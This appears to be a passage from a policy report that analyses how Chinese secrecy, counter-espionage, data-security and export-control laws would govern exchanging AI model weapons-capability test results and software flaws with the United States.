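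Models that anyone can download are much easier for foreign testers to access. Export controls have not so far covered models with public weights, as Reddie notes, and Chinese testers can run an American one in Beijing without permission. The American developer should be more careful about helping them, because expert comments on the model's weapon designs could still be a defense service under the ITAR.

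If the developer keeps a model on its own servers, the safest arrangement would be for the Chinese side to supply the questions and cleared American staff to run them. The Chinese testers would receive only the scores, which are not technology or technical data. The National Nuclear Security Administration had a similar arrangement with Anthropic, except that the agency ran the test itself and kept its questions secret. In the Chinese-American arrangement, the developer would see the questions and could train its next model on them, and the Chinese testers would have to trust the Americans' marking.

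The two sides could reduce that problem with an automatic grader. Chinese experts would write a program containing their answer key, American officials would inspect it, and it would run on the developer's servers and return a score. The officials would still see the answer key, and the grader could not easily judge a long, original answer. If the key contained technical data, the Chinese experts would be wise to keep a copy in China, because the ITAR would restrict its return.

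## China's state secrets and work secrets

Chinese testers who sent their questions or results to the United States would need to comply with China's Law on Guarding State Secrets. The law gives the government wide discretion to share secrets with foreigners. But the penalties for sharing them without permission are severe, and testers may struggle to find out beforehand whether their report contains a secret.

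China's legislature revised the law in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The State Council's detailed implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), followed in September.

### What makes something a state secret

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in English translation, defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, is identified through legal procedures, and may be known only by a limited number of people for a limited time. Because the definition requires a legal procedure, a model's account of how to make a weapon is not automatically a state secret in China, however dangerous it is. American Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from the moment it exists.

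The law lists seven subject areas:

- major policy decisions
- national defense and the armed forces
- diplomacy and foreign affairs, including secrets that China has promised a foreign party to keep
- economic and social development
- science and technology
- state security work and criminal investigations
- anything else that the national secrecy authority designates

A test report could fall into several of these areas, but it is a state secret only if its disclosure could also harm national security or interests. Officials classify a matter as confidential if a leak would cause harm, secret if the harm would be serious, and top secret if it would be extremely serious. Under the third subject area, China could treat an American test report received in confidence as one of its own state secrets, much as the United States would protect a Chinese report.

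Classification has two stages. First, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (the bureau), alone or with the ministry concerned, lists the secret matters in each field. The Central Military Commission does this for military matters. Each list gives the secrecy level, the maximum duration and who may have access. Then the organization that produces a piece of information checks it against the lists. Central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels, and city bodies only at the lower two. Under the bureau's classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), officials may not set a level above or below the listed one.

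The authorities give these lists only to the people who need them, and a list can itself be secret. A private developer or a foreign recipient therefore cannot simply look up whether weapons tests of AI models appear on one. If a matter meets the legal standard but no list clearly covers it, which is quite possible for something this new, the organization must propose a secrecy level and protect the information at that level. It has 10 working days to report the matter to the secrecy authorities, who have another 10 to decide, so a laboratory could wait about four weeks to learn whether a test result is a state secret.

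The 2025 rules also bar officials from classifying trade secrets, personal information, or information that is already lawfully public. A score that a Chinese laboratory has lawfully published therefore cannot later become a state secret. American rules also ban classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but neither the Chinese law nor its regulations do.

Chinese law, like American law, can protect a collection of harmless facts. If combined data reaches a certain precision or scale and meets the law's standard for secrecy, but no list covers it, the organization holding it must protect it and ask the responsible ministry to decide whether it is secret. A large set of test questions might qualify, even if every question came from a published paper.

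The rules on summaries matter more for a short warning. A Chinese organization that summarizes, edits or expands on a state secret must normally classify the new text at the same level. If the whole test report is secret, a one-line finding taken from it probably is too. To avoid this, whoever classifies the report can mark the "secret points", the passages that need protection. The 2025 rules require this for classified research projects when those passages can be clearly identified. A finding that reveals none of them is much more likely to be unclassified.

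### How secrecy ends

Secrecy lasts at most 10 years for confidential matters, 20 for secret and 30 for top secret, unless other rules apply. It ends automatically when the period expires, unless the organization that classified the matter, or its superior, has extended the period. Organizations must review their secrets every year and declassify any whose disclosure would no longer do harm.

If an organization keeps something secret while it is working on a decision and later chooses to announce it, the announcement itself also counts as declassification. Beijing could use this rule to warn every country, including the United States, that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon. Releasing the test's answer key this way would be reckless, because anyone could read it.

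An organization must review declassified information before publishing it and get consent from whoever originally classified it. Henan province's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, also requires that a declassified matter become a work secret if it meets the definition of one.

### Giving a secret to a foreign government

Until 2024, the law itself required a Chinese organization to get approval from the relevant department of the State Council or a provincial government, and to sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient, before giving a state secret to foreigners. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, a side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the revision replaced both requirements with an instruction to follow "relevant state provisions".

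The implementing regulations restored some of the detail by requiring the organization to review and assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement, and ensure that the recipient meets secrecy requirements. The same steps apply before a foreign employee learns a secret for work. But the regulations do not name the office that gives permission.

China already has a procedure for giving foreigners secret surveying and mapping data. Under the *对外提供涉密测绘成果管理办法*, posted by the Panjin city government, the Ministry of Natural Resources decides whether to release data for projects that the central government has approved. It must first consult the military's surveying department. The applicant must show that the project needs the data and that the amount and precision suit its purpose. No equivalent for AI test reports appears to be public, so the first ministry that wanted to send one might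 have to work out the procedure with the secrecy bureau.

Agreeing on terms with the United States could be difficult. American disclosure policy requires the recipient to protect secrets about as well as the United States does, while the Chinese regulations call for the Chinese side to supervise the recipient's precautions. Neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors, so a workable agreement would probably rely on written promises and cover very little material.

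The report may also contain another organization's secrets. If a laboratory checked a model's answers against classified information from the Ministry of State Security, the ministry would have to consent before anyone not already cleared to know that information could see it. Nobody may mail a secret document abroad, and carrying one out of the country requires approval. Top secret documents may not leave the country unless special rules allow it. Sending any state secret by ordinary email would be illegal, so a US-China incident channel would need protection that met Chinese secrecy standards.

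These rules would not stop China's leaders from sharing test results if they wanted to. Officials could declassify a finding, approve its disclosure or write a new procedure. China has no category of state secret that, like American nuclear weapons secrets, requires the legislature's permission before it goes abroad.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The revision did not change the definition, the seven subject areas, the three levels or the maximum durations. Most of its changes concern how officials manage secrets.

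| Subject | 2010 law | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of secret matters | Officials adjust them as circumstances change | The lists must also be necessary and reasonable, after expert assessment |
| Review of existing secrets | Regular | Every year |
| Marking the secret passages | Not mentioned | Allowed where possible |
| Data that becomes secret when combined | Not mentioned | Organizations must protect it |
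| Power to classify | Central, provincial and city bodies can delegate it | The secrecy authorities can also grant it directly in special cases |
| Disclosure to foreigners | Approval and an agreement, both written into the law | "Relevant state provisions" |
| Communist Party leadership of secrecy work | Not mentioned | Written into the law |
| Work secrets | Not mentioned | Organizations must protect them |

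Several of these changes should make secrecy more precise, and marking secret passages would help anyone preparing a test report for foreign readers. The combined-data rule, however, could make more of a report secret. Foreign companies worried most about the last addition, in Article 64.

### Work secrets

A work secret is information that an organization produces or obtains while performing its functions and that is not a state secret but would cause "certain adverse effects" if leaked. Article 64 requires "organs and units" to protect such information under separate rules. The law uses that term for state bodies and other organizations involved with state secrets.

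The October 2023 draft was more specific. It covered information whose disclosure would hinder an organization's work or harm national security or the public interest, and it required someone to designate the information as a work secret. The final text omits both the list of harms and the designation requirement. A legislative committee explained that work secrets were common in practice and needed regulation. Members of the legislature's standing committee wanted separate rules for them because they were not state secrets.

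Suppose a state laboratory in Beijing tests a Chinese model on questions about Nipah virus, and officials decide that nothing in the report is a state secret. Almost every unpublished part could still be a work secret. Disclosing the questions would spoil the next test, and disclosing ways around the model's safeguards would help attackers. Even the score might have "adverse effects" if it embarrassed the developer or the ministry that had approved the model, since Article 64 does not exclude that kind of harm.

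The implementing regulations require central government bodies to draw up lists of work secrets in their fields and file them with the secrecy bureau. If a serious leak occurs, the people directly responsible face disciplinary action. Neither the law nor the regulations make leaking a work secret a separate crime.

The detailed national rules that Article 64 provides for do not appear to be public. Henan's rules, issued almost two years after the revision, still refer only to unnamed "relevant state provisions". Officials may have written national rules and circulated them internally. Without published rules, it is unclear how a laboratory could lawfully send a work secret abroad, since the article on foreign disclosure covers only state secrets. The laboratory's ministry could probably approve sharing a work secret more easily than sharing a state secret. A laboratory director acting alone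 would have no rule to rely on, so refusing would be safer.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision widened the risk. *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, calls Article 64 perhaps the most important change. The firm warns that the definition of work secrets is open to "arbitrary, inconsistent or expansive interpretation" and might cover information that companies gather through ordinary research. It expects companies to censor themselves. The alert mentions the 2023 raids on consulting firms in China, but no case in which a work secret was the central issue.

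The Geotechnopolit newsletter's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says the concept of work secrets "primarily applies to government staff". Civil servants have had a duty to keep work secrets since 2005, and the newsletter compares these secrets to the sensitive but unclassified information that American agencies protect. It acknowledges that the wording is ambiguous and that foreign companies have valid concerns. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* agrees that the concept is old and that the amendments mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) expects little effect on most multinationals' ordinary business but advises high-tech companies to take more care.

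The text supports the narrower view of who must protect work secrets. WilmerHale also reads another article of the law too broadly, concluding that every organization, regardless of ownership, must appoint secrecy staff. That duty applies only to organizations involved with state secrets, and the Mondaq piece *message from the revisions to the law on guarding state secrets* notes that the 2014 regulations already imposed it.

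Even on the narrower view, Article 64 binds the scientists and officials who would write and send the Chinese test reports in an exchange. They could face discipline for releasing something that a foreign company might consider harmless.

### The Counter-Espionage Law and prison terms

The Counter-Espionage Law poses a greater risk to people outside government. Before its 2023 revision, the law's definition of espionage covered obtaining or illegally providing "state secrets" and "intelligence". The revision, in force since July 1, 2023, adds other documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests, according to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) and LexisNexis' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023). A work secret or an unclassified transcript about weapons could fall within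 this wider definition. The foreign party involved does not have to be a spy agency.

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that the law does not define these terms and creates risks for companies, journalists and researchers. *China national security laws implications beyond borders*, by the American research organization CNA, concludes that the revision puts such material on the same level as state secrets, so routine professional work could count as espionage.

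CNA's comparison goes too far in two ways. First, the law forbids providing the material "illegally", so a transfer that the responsible Chinese authorities had approved should be safe. A scientist who privately emailed the same file to a colleague in California would be at much greater risk. Second, the penalties differ. China Daily's text provides for a warning or up to 15 days' detention for espionage that does not amount to a crime, with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). If the illegal gains are larger, the fine can be up to five times the gains.

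Prison terms come from Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, which covers state secrets and intelligence but does not mention the wider class of documents. This protects people less than it might seem to. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted "intelligence" as matters concerning national security and interests that are not public, or that official rules say should not be. Much of an unpublished weapons test could meet that description. The court also set out the usual penalties for passing material abroad:

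| What the person sends abroad | Usual prison term |
|---|---|
| A confidential state secret, or intelligence | Up to 5 years |
| A secret-level state secret, or three or more confidential ones | 5 to 10 years |
| A top secret state secret, or three or more secret-level ones | 10 years to life |

Greater harm can move a case into a higher sentencing range, and the Criminal Law allows the death penalty in the most serious cases. Under the court's interpretation, someone who sends unmarked material abroad is still guilty of providing state secrets if they knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests.

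In a suspected leak, investigators ask the secrecy authorities whether the material was a state secret or intelligence. The authorities have 30 days to answer and can extend this by another 30. A tester may therefore get a firm answer about a report's status only after sending it. Under the secrecy bureau's rules on investigating leaks (*泄密案件查处办法*), a leak has occurred if a secret goes beyond the people allowed to know it, unless someone can prove that no unauthorized person learned it. American export rules are less strict because they do not count potential access as a release.

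Foreigners face these risks too. CNA cites a Japanese pharmaceutical executive whom China detained on suspicion of espionage in March 2023, before the wider definition took effect. A Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in July 2025. The authorities have not publicly explained what he did, so other foreigners can learn little from the case about what is prohibited.

### Three Chinese testers

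Suppose three Chinese organizations each run the Nipah test on the same model and get similar results. The first, a government institute, must check its report against the lists of secrets and protect anything that might qualify. If it lacks the power to classify, it must refer the matter to a higher authority. Before publishing even a summary, it must review the contents item by item. Even if the report contains no state secrets, the unpublished parts will probably be work secrets. Staff in classified posts also need approval to travel abroad, so the scientist who best understands the test might not be free to discuss it with Americans in Geneva.

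The second is a university that runs the test under a contract with a ministry. If the work is classified, the ministry must set its secrecy level and sign a confidentiality agreement with the university. Those doing the work must normally be Chinese citizens. The university can apply the ministry's classification to the results without having classification powers of its own, and the ministry can also delegate it the power to classify specific matters. Under a 2016 national rule, *涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法*, graduate students on such projects can generally handle only the lowest level of secret.

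The university has much more freedom outside the contract. If one of its professors tests a downloadable American model using published papers and no government information, the results will probably not be state secrets. But a professor who also works on the ministry's project might find it hard to write new questions without drawing on what she learned there. An undated rule on Southwest Jiaotong University's website, *对外科技交流保密提醒制度*, requires people in her position to sign a secrecy pledge before going abroad for a scientific exchange. For exchanges with foreigners inside China, they must report to their organization beforehand and fill in a registration form.

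The third tester, a private AI company, has the most freedom under secrecy law. If it does no classified work, it is probably not one of the "organs and units" that must identify state secrets and protect work secrets. Its unpublished results would normally be trade secrets, which the 2025 rules bar officials from classifying. The company must still protect any state secret it learns, because that duty applies to every business and citizen.

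The company's position changes if it takes a classified contract or bases its test questions on secret information from a ministry. If it gives its report to a regulator, the regulator's copy could become a work secret, because Article 64 covers information that a state body "obtains" as well as information it produces. The article has no rule for the company's original. American law has a similar gap when a company lends its test report to a government agency.

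The company could probably send an American developer a one-line warning without breaking the State Secrets Law. Sending transcripts would be riskier because of the Counter-Espionage Law, and a careful company would want written approval from a ministry first. Even if the company were sure its report contained no secrets, it would still have to check the rules on important data and export licenses.

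## China's controls on data and technology leaving the country

A private Chinese company that finds no state secrets in its Nipah report must still check two sets of rules before sending it to the United States. Whether it can send the report depends on how much harm a leak could do to China under data law, and mainly on whether the report explains how to make something on a control list under export-control law. The company can probably send a bare score under both. It would need an export license to send correct, unpublished instructions for producing the virus, and it might also need to pass a security assessment that can take more than eleven weeks.

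The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the security assessment. The Ministry of Commerce issues most of the export licenses.

### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form" in DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), so a printed transcript counts. The law requires officials to protect data according to the harm that a leak or misuse could do. In practice, data falls into three grades. Core data, which gets the strictest protection, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data comes next, though the law does not define it. Everything else is ordinary data, which a company can usually send abroad without asking the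 CAC unless it includes personal information.

Several articles matter for a test report:

- Article 21 tells ministries and regions to draw up catalogs of important data in their fields.
- Article 25 applies export controls to data that belongs to a controlled category.
- Article 26 lets China respond in kind if another country discriminates against it in trade or investment involving data.
- Article 31 governs important data going abroad. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecom networks, follow the Cybersecurity Law, and everyone else follows rules led by the CAC.
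- Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval.

A company that illegally sends important data abroad faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000). In serious cases, the fine can reach 10 million yuan and the company can lose its business license. The staff responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each. Violating the rules on core data can also lead to prosecution. These penalties are much lighter than those for passing state secrets abroad.

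Article 38 of the law also protects the company by requiring state bodies to keep trade secrets they learn in their work confidential and forbidding them to give those secrets to others illegally. A ministry that had received the company's transcripts would be wise to get the company's consent before forwarding them to Washington.

### How data becomes important

The main guide to what counts as important data is GB/T 43697-2024, a recommended rather than compulsory national standard in force since October 1, 2024. CISTEC, a Japanese center that studies export controls, reports that in 2021 Chinese officials began work on a separate standard for identifying important data, and that they circulated three drafts in 2022 but never issued it. Its guidelines became an appendix to the 2024 standard instead.

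Important data, as Huld, in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*, translates the definition, is data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety if someone leaked, altered or destroyed it. It must also concern a particular field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale. Data that affects only one organization or individual citizens generally does not qualify. The standard grades data by what a leak would harm and how badly:

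| What a leak would harm | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | Lesser harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core | Important | Ordinary |
| Only an organization or individuals | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |

Even lesser harm to national security is enough to classify data as important. Under this table, a transcript with working instructions for a biological weapon might even be core data, but two paragraphs on growing a virus do not fit the standard's definition of core data well. It defines core data as important data with unusually wide coverage, precision, scale or depth that could directly affect "political security".

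The appendix lists 18 factors to consider. One is whether someone could use the data to make biological weapons or commit bioterrorism. Another covers unpublished cyberattack methods and serious undisclosed software flaws, and a third covers data that could help someone sabotage a nuclear facility. AI appears only in a catch-all item, near the end of a long list of fields whose security the data might affect. The appendix also covers the design principles, production methods and experimental data of export-controlled items, which include many weapons chemicals, though it does not name chemical weapons.

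The same item covers data related to China's scientific and technological strength. An official could argue that this includes an unpublished score for a leading Chinese model, because it shows how capable the model is, but that argument seems weak for a single number. Matching a factor is also not enough, since a leak would have to cause the kind of harm shown in the table.

The company can grade the score separately from the transcripts because, as Huld explains, the standard treats statistics calculated from other data as "derived data", which can have its own grade. But under the standard, companies should also consider what data reveals when combined, and use the highest grade that any factor supports. A harmless score attached to a full set of transcripts would therefore get the transcripts' grade.

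### Data that no authority has designated

In March 2024 the CAC made the system much easier for companies. Companies must still identify and declare important data, but they do not have to apply for a security assessment for such data unless a ministry or region has told them it is important or publicly announced this (*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translated by Hao, 2024). *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* (Luo and Dan, 2024) describes the changes as significant and consisting mainly of exemptions.

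No Chinese ministry is clearly in charge of AI weapons tests. The Data Security Law divides responsibility by sector, and a test of whether an AI model can help someone grow Nipah virus could fall under the health, science or industry ministry. No public catalog appears to list the results of such tests, though a ministry can privately notify a company that its results are covered.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) lists the data that needs clearance before it leaves the city's free-trade zone. Its section on the car industry includes street images and traffic data that could reveal the location of military areas. Under the March 2024 rule, companies in such a zone can send data abroad without a security assessment if it is not on the zone's list.

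Huld reads the rule to mean that data no regulator has identified as important "will not be considered as such". That goes a little further than the text, which removes the need for an assessment but keeps the duty to identify and declare important data. If a company declared an alarming transcript, it might prompt a ministry to designate it as important. Staying silent could save time, but the company would have trouble explaining its silence if the transcript leaked.

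The rule also exempts data produced in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data, so Chinese and American universities could exchange draft methods for an uplift trial. Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year is also generally exempt, but sensitive information, such as medical records, usually requires a standard contract or a certification even for a few people. Removing names from the trial participants' records would be simpler than meeting these requirements.

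China's exemption for emergencies that threaten life, health or property covers only personal information. A company that wanted to send important data abroad to warn of an imminent attack would have no such exemption, and the ordinary assessment would be far too slow.

### The security assessment

If the health ministry tells the company that its Nipah transcripts are important data, the company must follow the procedure in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), as amended in 2024. It first assesses the risks itself, looking at why the transfer is necessary, how sensitive the data is and whether the recipient can protect it. It submits this assessment with an application letter, the agreement it plans to sign with the recipient, and anything else the CAC requires.

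| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the application is complete | Provincial cyberspace office | 5 working days |
| Deciding whether to accept it | CAC | 7 working days |
| Assessing the transfer | CAC, with ministries and specialist bodies | 45 working days, or longer for complicated cases |
| Asking for a second review | The company | Within 15 working days of the result |

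The official steps can therefore take 57 working days even if nothing goes wrong, and the company also needs time to prepare its own assessment. The result of a second review is final.

The CAC considers the purpose of the transfer and whether it is necessary, so a short report is more likely to be approved. If the Americans need only a warning, the company will struggle to justify sending several hundred pages of transcripts. The CAC also considers the recipient country's data laws and cybersecurity, and whether the recipient's data protection meets Chinese standards. These judgments are partly political when the recipient is an American government agency.

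The agreement with the recipient may be the hardest part. It must specify where and for how long the recipient will store the data, restrict onward transfers, and set out remedies and a way to settle disputes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation might have to promise not to show the transcripts to American intelligence agencies, and would probably be reluctant to accept liability to a Chinese company. The rules allow "another document with legal effect" instead of a contract, so the two governments could perhaps negotiate one agreement for all their testers.

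Approval now lasts three years, up from two, and the CAC can extend it by another three. This would suit regular exchanges, because a company could get approval before it had anything urgent to send. But the company must apply again if the type of data or the purpose changes, or if a change in the recipient country's laws affects security. Its application would therefore have to describe future reports precisely enough to satisfy the CAC while still covering unexpected material in the transcripts.

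The procedure would still apply if the transcripts stayed on a server in Beijing but a foreign organization could look them up or download them, because the CAC's application guidelines treat such access as a transfer abroad. Under the Data Security Law, the government can also review any data activity that may affect national security, and its decision is final.

### Changes since 2025

The Network Data Security Management Regulations took effect on January 1, 2025. The State Council issued them, so they rank above the CAC's own rules. They repeat the exemption for important data that no authority has designated, which means the CAC could not withdraw it alone. They also require a company to assess the risks before it gives important data to anyone else, unless it is carrying out a legal duty, and forbid it to export data beyond the purpose and scope that the CAC approved.

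China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, the most notable additions concern state support for AI, including for making AI programs more secure. These additions may encourage more testing, but state support for AI security does not permit sending the results abroad.

China is issuing more detailed guidance sector by sector. Linklaters' *China new guidance on classifying data and identifying important data* describes draft guidelines for finance, open for comment until February 23, 2026, under which firms would inventory their data and report certain important data to their regulator. Similar guidelines for AI could end the present uncertainty, but they could also name the most useful parts of a test report as important data, which would remove the exemption for those parts.

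### Export controls on technical information

Sending ordinary data abroad may still require an export license. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers controlled items and "any technical materials or other data related to such items", in LexisNexis' translation, *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. Regulations on dual-use items followed on December 1, 2024, along with a single control list. The list has about 700 items, according to the Trade Commissioner Service's *China’s dual-use export control regulations*, a Canadian government guide.

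The Ministry of Commerce's control list defines technology as specialized information and knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a product. As under the American Export Administration Regulations (EAR), this definition covers correct production steps but not a test score. The word "specialized" probably excludes general laboratory methods, but the list lacks the EAR's detailed test for separating them from controlled steps.

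The controls do not apply to information in the public domain, meaning information that is already public and that anyone can use further without restrictions other than copyright. A confidential transcript does not qualify unless its contents are public elsewhere. The exclusion for basic research is narrower than the American one. It covers work on fundamental principles that has essentially no practical purpose, whereas a weapons test has a practical purpose. A Chinese university may not be able to rely on its intention to publish, as an American university can.

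| What a passage explains | Entry on the Chinese list | Who handles the export |
|---|---|---|
| Making Nipah virus | 1E301 | Ministry of Commerce |
| Modifying anthrax to resist treatment | 1E301, unless officials treat it as military technology | Ministry of Commerce |
| Making hydrogen fluoride, which has weapons uses | 1E302 | Ministry of Commerce |
| Making ricin or sarin | None for technology; separate rules on monitored chemicals apply | Mainly the industry ministry |
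| Testing an AI model in general | None found | Nobody, unless another rule applies |

The biological entry, 1E301, covers technology for using listed organisms as well as developing and producing them, so it is broader than its American counterpart. The list has 50 entries for human and animal viruses, including dengue and the virus that causes COVID-19. It also covers pathogens that are newly discovered in China or whose biological characteristics have changed markedly, if they could seriously harm people or animals. A company whose model explained how to turn a harmless virus into a dangerous one therefore could not rely on the virus's absence from the list.

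China's older rules on monitored chemicals control chemical weapons and many of their ingredients, as well as ricin, a plant toxin. They also cover production technology, which only government-designated companies may trade. An AI developer would apparently have to use one of these companies to send a transcript on making sarin abroad, following a procedure designed for chemical shipments.

AI models are not on the control list. The list's computer category covers high-performance computers and software for simulating missiles, but its section for computer technology is empty. The information-security category covers equipment for breaking encryption and technology specially designed for it, so part of a transcript from a cyber test could need a license if the model found a new way to break encryption.

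The Ministry of Commerce can also quickly impose temporary controls on items that are not on the list, with the approval of the State Council. These controls can last up to two years and be extended twice, according to CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation of the dual-use regulations. Under a catch-all rule, exporters also need a license for unlisted technology if they know, or should know, that it could endanger China's security or contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The ministry could therefore stop a private company from sending even a test score abroad if it was willing to call the score a security risk.

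### When telling a foreigner counts as an export

China's definition of an export covers both sending controlled items out of the country and Chinese citizens or organizations providing them to foreign organizations or individuals. If the company's Chinese staff in Shanghai show the Nipah steps to an American toxicologist in the same office, that may count as an export. This resembles the American deemed-export rule, but the Chinese definition has no exception for foreigners with permanent residence.

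Read literally, the rule also applies to Chinese citizens abroad. A Chinese virologist in San Francisco needs no American license to tell a colleague what she already knows, but she may need a Chinese one if that knowledge is controlled technology she learned in China. It is unclear how the ministry would enforce this against someone talking in a California laboratory.

The regulations cover transfers through donation, exhibition, cooperation and assistance as well as sales. The control list counts training and consulting as ways of transferring technology. A Chinese expert on a call with American testers can discuss how the company scored the model, but cannot correct the model's production steps.

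### Applying for a Chinese license

To get a license for a single transfer, the company must submit a contract or similar document, a technical description or test report, and proof of who will use the information and why. The Ministry of Commerce has 45 working days to decide after accepting the application, not counting time spent consulting experts or checking the recipient. There is no fixed deadline for cases that need approval from the State Council or the Central Military Commission. Sending the American government instructions for making a dangerous virus could well require that approval.

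A general license lasts up to three years and allows repeated transfers to named recipients. It would suit a regular exchange, but applicants need an internal compliance system, a record of exporting the items concerned, and fairly stable recipients. A company sending its first test report would not qualify. A company unsure whether a passage is controlled can ask the ministry, which must answer "in a timely fashion".

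In December 2024 the ministry banned exports of dual-use items to American military users. If that ban is still in force, the company could not send controlled passages to the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. It could still apply for permission to send them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The center might then need Chinese permission to pass the transcripts to its British counterpart. CISTEC's *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例」が公布、12/1施行* (2024) says the regulations introduced re-export controls similar to America's, including rules for foreign products with Chinese content. They also added a watch list of foreign users to the existing list of banned ones. China would find it hard to enforce these rules against an American agency, but it could refuse the agency's next license application.

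Data law and export law can apply to the same passage. CISTEC points out that under the 2024 standard, data on export-controlled technologies can count as important data, so a company may have to comply with both laws at once. The Nipah steps could therefore require both a security assessment and a license, each with its own application. If a ministry decided not to designate the steps as important data, that would remove the need for the assessment but not for the license.

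### The catalog of restricted technologies

China also keeps a separate catalog of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 version. The catalog bans the export of certain security technology that involves state secrets and is used by Chinese government bodies and companies, such as threat-detection tools. A tester who used such a tool in a cyber test would need to keep its workings out of any report sent abroad.

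The restricted part includes newly discovered crop genes and "unique" methods of genetic manipulation, either of which might appear in the transcript of a biology test. Since 2020 it has also covered some AI technologies, including speech recognition and personalized recommendations. A company can describe a weapons test without explaining how those two technologies work, so the current AI entries should rarely limit what it can share.

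If the AI-related additions that China has proposed covered methods of testing models or getting around their safeguards, a company might need permission to describe how it ran a test. That would hinder even an exchange limited to test methods.

A company needs permission in two stages to export restricted technology. The Ministry of Commerce first has 30 working days to review the proposed export. The company can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party only after the ministry approves, and it must then apply for an export license.

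### Foreign inspectors

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires organizations to get approval before giving a foreign "judicial or law enforcement" body any data stored in mainland China, including ordinary data. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous models, and an American inspector from such a body asked a Chinese laboratory for its test transcripts, the laboratory would need approval to hand over even a score. In serious cases, violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan for the organization and up to 500,000 yuan for the responsible staff.

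On an ordinary reading, an arms-control inspector does not belong to such a body, because the inspector checks whether a country is keeping its promises and does not investigate crimes or bring cases. But the Chinese term for law enforcement also covers agencies that enforce regulations, and the article does not define it. The article might well cover an inspector from the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose agents investigate breaches of American export law. It probably would not cover a scientist from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although both people work for the Commerce Department.

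Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) considers a broad reading of the law, one that covers requests from foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes as well as requests from foreign authorities. The firm expected the Chinese government to issue more detailed rules. Without a clear definition, a laboratory would be wise to ask for approval regardless of who the inspector works for.

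Even if the article applied, it would not prevent inspections that Beijing wanted. China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under relevant laws and "international treaties or agreements", or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An inspection agreement could name the office that approves requests and set a deadline for its answer. China already lets international inspectors check sensitive sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

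The agreement would also have to address export controls, because showing a foreign inspector the Nipah steps in Beijing can count as an export even if the inspector takes nothing home.

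## Software flaws found during cyberattack tests

A cyberattack test can uncover a real flaw in software that is in use. In many tests, the AI model attacks a practice network with weaknesses the testers planted, and the results endanger nobody. But practice networks often run ordinary commercial programs, and a strong model may break in through a flaw the testers didn't know about. Hospitals and banks in both the United States and China may run the same program.

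Knowledge of a software flaw can help people fix the program or attack it before it is fixed. Unlike instructions for growing Nipah virus, this knowledge becomes much less dangerous once the maker has issued a fix and users have installed it. Chinese and American law therefore both favor telling the maker. Chinese rules forbid telling a rival government until the flaw is public, while American export rules sometimes allow it.

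Suppose an AI developer in Shanghai or San Francisco is testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the model finds a serious flaw in hospital records software. A Canadian company makes the software and has customers in both China and the United States.

### China's 2021 rules on flaws

In July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on security flaws in network products, according to Duan and Xie, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The rules took effect that September and cover hardware and software makers, companies that run networks, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws, a group that includes the Shanghai developer.

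The developer can report the flaw to the Canadian company. According to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the rules encourage people who find a flaw to report it to the product's maker. They do not require the maker to be Chinese.

The maker must then pass the report to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rules place this duty on the maker, but the summary of a podcast by Lostri, Cary and del Rosso (2023), *China's Approach to Software Vulnerabilities Reporting*, assigns it to researchers, and the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) assigns it to network operators. The Shanghai developer would have to meet the deadline for a flaw in its own product, but the rules only encourage it to tell the ministry about a flaw in someone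 else's.

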